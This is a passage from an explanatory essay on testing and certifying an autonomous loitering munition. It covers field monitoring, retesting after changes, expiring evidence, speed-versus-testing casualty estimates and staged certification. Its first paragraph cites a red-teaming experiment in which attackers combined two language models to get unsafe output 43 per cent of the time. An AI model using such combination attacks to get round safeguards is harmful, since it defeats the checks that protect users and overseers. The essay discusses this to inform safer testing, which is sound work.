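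The preference for narrow claims still applies, because it is much easier to verify that the munition stays within its boundary than that it classifies lorries correctly. The warning about combining parts also applies. The researchers cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve weapons, but a munition that passes every test can still attack the wrong place if an agent in the command system draws the munition's search area around the wrong village.

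### After the munition enters service

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, with continuous monitoring. A loitering munition is hard to monitor because it destroys itself and any recorder on board. It would have to transmit its images and match scores before impact, and jamming could block the transmission. Even when the images arrive, nobody may be able to visit the wreck and confirm what the target was.

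Analysts could still learn something without knowing the true target. If match scores averaged 0.97 in tests and 0.92 in the field, the vehicles, weather or camera have probably changed. Analysts could also learn from flights that operators abort and from unarmed practice flights over traffic at home. But match scores would not reveal a decoy that the software confidently takes for a tank, because the decoy would score high.

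Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of an agent as approved, replaying some live inputs through it and comparing the results with those of the version in service. With the munition, a difference would point to altered software or a faulty computer. The comparison would not reveal a scratched lens, because both copies would receive the same bad images.

When something changes, testers need to know which evidence they can keep:

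| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New layout on the operator's screen | Operator study |
| Retrained recogniser | Simulation, red-team and live results on target choice, and the operator study if the software's mistakes have changed |
| New camera or lens | Results on target choice, starting with the reusable drone |
| New enemy decoy | Red-team results and any estimate of wrong attacks where the decoy is in use |
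| Move from desert to farmland | Results on target choice, and the wargame if commanders would use it differently |

Developers can reduce retesting by separating critical software from the rest, which the Department of Defense calls code isolation. A change to the screen layout then needs only limited testing, because it can't affect the code that chooses targets. The separation itself still needs testing, and it doesn't prevent changes from affecting operators, since a new layout may hide the abort button without altering the targeting code.

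The decoy and the move to farmland involve no update to the munition, so retesting only after updates would miss both changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that assurance cases traditionally assume the product and the evidence are fairly stable. It recommends that assurance cases for AI agents also track events that invalidate the argument and changes in assumptions.

An expiry date is a simple way to do this. The army could decide that its evidence on target choice lapses after six months, on any retraining, or on the first confirmed report of a new decoy, whichever comes first. The six months would be a guess, but it would force someone to review the evidence. Richard and colleagues add that each remaining uncertainty should have someone responsible for it, and the neglect of Patriot's training problems shows why. The army must also decide in advance what happens when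 the evidence expires. Grounding the munition in the middle of a battle might be unacceptable, but the army could restrict it to desert or require permission for each attack until testers update the evidence.

### Speed against testing

Testing takes time, and troops may die for lack of a weapon that is still being tested. Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between military hardware, which governments buy over decades, and software, which has to change within days or hours. They cite Ukraine as evidence that updating software quickly can affect battlefield results within months, and give AI-assisted drone navigation as their example. This is good evidence for fast updates, but not for skipping tests of target choice, since a drone that navigates better may still attack the wrong vehicle. They themselves recommend starting adversarial testing by 2027 and demonstrating step-by-step certification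 by 2029.

Suppose a brigade at war loses six soldiers a month whom the munition would have saved, and the remaining tests take three months. Then 18 soldiers would die during the delay. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault that would kill 20 civilians or friendly soldiers before anyone withdrew the munition, and that the tests would find it 80 per cent of the time. Testing would then save 0.3 × 0.8 × 20, or 4.8 lives on average, which is fewer than the 18 lost by waiting, so the case for fielding the munition immediately is stronger.

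Fielding the munition immediately is the worse choice if the brigade already has artillery that does nearly as well. The munition would then save only one soldier a month, so delaying it for testing would lead to three deaths. Immediate fielding is also worse if the fault is hard to notice and kills 100 people before the army withdraws the munition, because testing would then save 24 lives. In peacetime, a delay may cause almost no immediate deaths, but an army that waits too long could enter a war without the weapon.

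The calculation treats all deaths alike, which is a serious simplification. Under the law of war, a weapon that crews cannot direct at military targets is unlawful however many soldiers it saves. The calculation also ignores the chance that an accident will take the weapon out of service. Troops lost much of Patriot's protection after the F/A-18 shootdown, and a rushed munition that hits a bus could likewise be withdrawn for longer than the tests would have taken.

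Combat is also a kind of test, and supporters of rapid fielding can fairly argue that engineers may learn more about jamming from three weeks at the front than from a year on a range. They learn less about wrong targets, because a crew that destroys a tractor behind enemy lines may never find out that it wasn't an armoured vehicle.

Some of the delay comes from waiting for a test slot. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that US facilities for testing electronic-warfare systems are booked all year, which leaves little room for another test when engineers find a fault or change the software. Most tests there last a few weeks, cost a great deal and produce only a couple of thousand runs. If a two-week retest has to wait six months for a slot, adding facilities would save far more time than shortening the test. The order of tests also affects the delay, so a red team that could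 find a disqualifying fault in two weeks should usually start before a three-month series of flights.

The army could also field the munition in stages. The Department of Defense describes "task-based certification", in which a system qualifies for limited tasks first and adds others as evidence accumulates, much as human operators do in training. Once engineers had fixed the problem with hot engines, the army could allow daytime flights over closely watched desert, with one operator for each munition, while testing continued for farmland and towns. Soldiers would get some of the benefit sooner, and an undiscovered fault would probably do less harm.

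Commanders might ignore the limits when they were losing, as five of the eight teams did in the wargame. The planning software could enforce the limits by refusing to accept a town as a search area. But an enemy that learned of this would have good reason to park its tanks in towns, and the army would then come under pressure to remove the restriction before the tests were finished.
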